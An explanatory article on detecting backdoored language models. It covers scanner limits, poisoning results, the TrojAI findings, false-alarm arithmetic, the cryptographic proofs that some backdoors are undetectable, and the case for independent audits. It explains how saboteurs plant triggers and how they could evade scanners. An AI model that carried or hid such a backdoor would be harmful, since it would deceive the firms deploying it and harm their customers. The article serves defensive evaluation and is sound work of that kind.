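Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits. The scanner needs the model files, so a firm that can reach a model only through an API can't run it. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to prove a model is theirs. The researchers mostly studied fixed trigger phrases, and they note that a saboteur could train a model to ignore phrases that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

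Another reason for caution is that the tests used much more heavily poisoned data than an attacker may need. For the fixed-response backdoor, about half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during the original training with only 250 poisoned documents, roughly one in a million. The Microsoft team did not test this kind of poisoning. A model may memorise such rare documents less strongly, and because they came from websites, the trigger may not follow the marker that opens a user's turn.

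The retailer should therefore scan the original download before fine-tuning it, since fine-tuning might erase the memorised text but leave part of the backdoor. It should also scan the finished model, in case the fine-tuning data introduced a new backdoor.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption, that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned examples. They used their own backdoor, which responded to the meaning of a message instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The result comes from a single backdoor, but it suggests that the scanner could easily miss triggers based on meaning.

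A different proposed method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not a backdoor that those prompts never activate. The method then compares the two models on 5,180 new prompts, in 518 groups, to find the groups where they differ most.

One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method ranked related prompts near the top of the list, scoring 0.74 for the first ten groups, where 1 is perfect and random order scores 0.01. It scored 0.34 for a DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The method also detected political censorship in a Qwen model, so it may help with context-dependent flaws too. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a buyer's own prompts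 might contain nothing similar. A person must also read the list and decide whether anything is wrong.

Other searches have had mixed results. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to bring out that behaviour never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding general jailbreaks instead. Trying about 24,000 candidates and ranking them by how often they produced the behaviour did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged, so although the ranking can recognise a trigger, the test didn't show that a buyer could find one.

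Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explores comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. The comparison could help the retailer check its fine-tuning partner's work, but it could not find a backdoor already in the base model.

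### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with, but on large models the signs of a trojan become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the trojan. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing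 power.

Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and no team found a way to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids the problem of too many possible inputs by using memorised text, but doesn't solve the problem of abstract triggers.

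The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. A scanner alarm is therefore a good reason to reject or investigate a model, but it does not prove that anyone sabotaged it.

### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

How much a buyer should trust an alarm depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a fixed-response backdoor and a firm scans 100,000 models. At the Microsoft team's detection rate of 88%, it would find 88 of the 100 backdoored models. The number of false alarms among the other 99,900 is unknown, because 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

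| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 99,900 sound models | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |

All of these rates are compatible with no false alarms in 13 scans. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without an alarm.

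False alarms matter less here than in many other kinds of screening, because the scanner reports the phrase that caused the alarm and an engineer can try it on new prompts in a few minutes. There is probably nothing wrong if a phrase about biology produces similar answers about biology, but the firm should reject the model if a meaningless string makes it abuse every user.

If the scanner raised no false alarms, 99,912 models would pass, including the 12 backdoored models it missed. A clean scan would therefore lower the chance that a given model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,300, a far larger reduction than the retailer would get from a million random test messages. But this applies only to backdoors like the ones in the tests. If the scanner detected other kinds half as often, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 1,800, and it would stay at 1 in 1,000 if the saboteur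 had designed the backdoor to evade the scanner.

The value of a scan also depends on how much a backdoor could cost. If the retailer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £20,000 in fraudulent refunds, its expected loss is £20. A scan with an 88% detection rate would save it £17.60 on average, less than the cost of an engineer's time. A bank that lets a model influence large payments has much more to gain from scanning.

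### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may find more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

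Their theorems concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model h that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly returns a different model, h̃, and keeps a key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into x′ so that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The company could then sell applicants advice on which final digits of the loan amount to change.

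The first theorem covers black-box access, where the bank can send inputs to the model and see the answers but can't look inside. The company adds a component that checks whether small details of an application form a valid digital signature, and reverses the decision if they do. Without the key, finding such an application would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The bank therefore has practically no chance of finding even one input where the backdoored model h̃ and the original model h disagree. This construction works for any classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the backdoor can survive further training.

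With full access, the bank might notice the extra component. The researchers proved a stronger result for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The company follows the normal training procedure with the correct data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Even a bank that sees the weights, the training data and those numbers can't efficiently distinguish the model from an honest one. Doing so would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, either one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or one about detecting a hidden cluster in a large random network.

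Nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models trained in the usual way, but later work has applied part of the idea to language models. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic check directly into a model's weights, so that a defender who had the weights still couldn't work out the trigger.

An outsider who can only poison training data has fewer options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that such an attacker can't hide a trigger's rule this way if the model can learn the rule only from labels marking which examples should set off the trigger. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no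 backdoor that worked and resisted reconstruction.

This doesn't help a buyer much before an attack, because it requires examples of messages that set off the backdoor. But if fraudsters had already used a complicated trigger hundreds of times, the retailer could train a filter on their messages.

Practical scanning can still be useful despite these results. The theorems show that a skilled saboteur who controls the training or the weights could build an undetectable backdoor, but they don't show that every saboteur will. Someone who plants an ordinary trigger phrase through poisoned fine-tuning data may well leave memorised text that a scanner can find. Scanning forces attackers to use more difficult methods, but a clean scan can never prove that a model has no backdoor.

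A buyer can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the precise changes that trigger the backdoor. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise would make the model useless for honest customers.

### Whether new results in cryptography weaken the theorems

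In late November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. According to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one describes a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attacks with ordinary computers and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. The theorem on random Fourier features still stands because it relies on general lattices, which lack the special structure that the attack exploits.

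On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which include digital signatures. The black-box theorem holds as long as one signature scheme is secure, so a saboteur could switch to one that remains safe. Neither announcement concerns the hidden-cluster problem that the theorem on networks with one hidden layer relies on.

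### The case for independent auditors

The security company Semgrep argued in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (July 2026) that nobody has tools that can reliably detect tampering or backdoors in AI models. It called for independent auditors and standards for documenting where models come from. Semgrep sells software-security products, so it has an interest in firms worrying about their suppliers, but the evidence from scanners and blind audits largely supports its claim about detection tools.

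The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees on the need for independent verification but objects to treating the problem as reverse engineering. It argues that buyers need reliable records of a model's ancestry, training that others can reproduce, and ways to tell whether someone has altered the file. This correction is useful because skill at reading weights can't replace evidence about how a developer produced them. However, reproducing a large model's training is rarely practical, so an auditor would usually have to examine the original process.

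TrojAI's final report also recommends that organisations set up a dedicated red team or a certification body to test models before critical use. If 1,000 firms each spent 48 hours examining the same model, they would use 48,000 hours in total. A single shared audit of 2,000 hours could be much more thorough and would take the equivalent of two hours per firm.

A developer might also let one trusted auditor examine its training data under a confidentiality agreement, even if it would never show the data to every customer. That access made the biggest difference in Anthropic's 2025 audit. The auditor could also run several scanners on the weights and check who was able to change the data.

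This arrangement would have problems too. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that often fails models may lose business. Even an honest auditor can be wrong, as the UK AI Security Institute's team was about three of its five models. Developers who release models for free may also refuse to take part, since they have no contract with the firms that want the audit.

Auditing a model during training could catch more than auditing it after release. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers supplied by someone else. If an auditor supplied the numbers, the developer could not hide a pattern in them. The proof would take much more computation than the training, and the method suits a developer following a standard recipe better than one using its own expertise to design the model.
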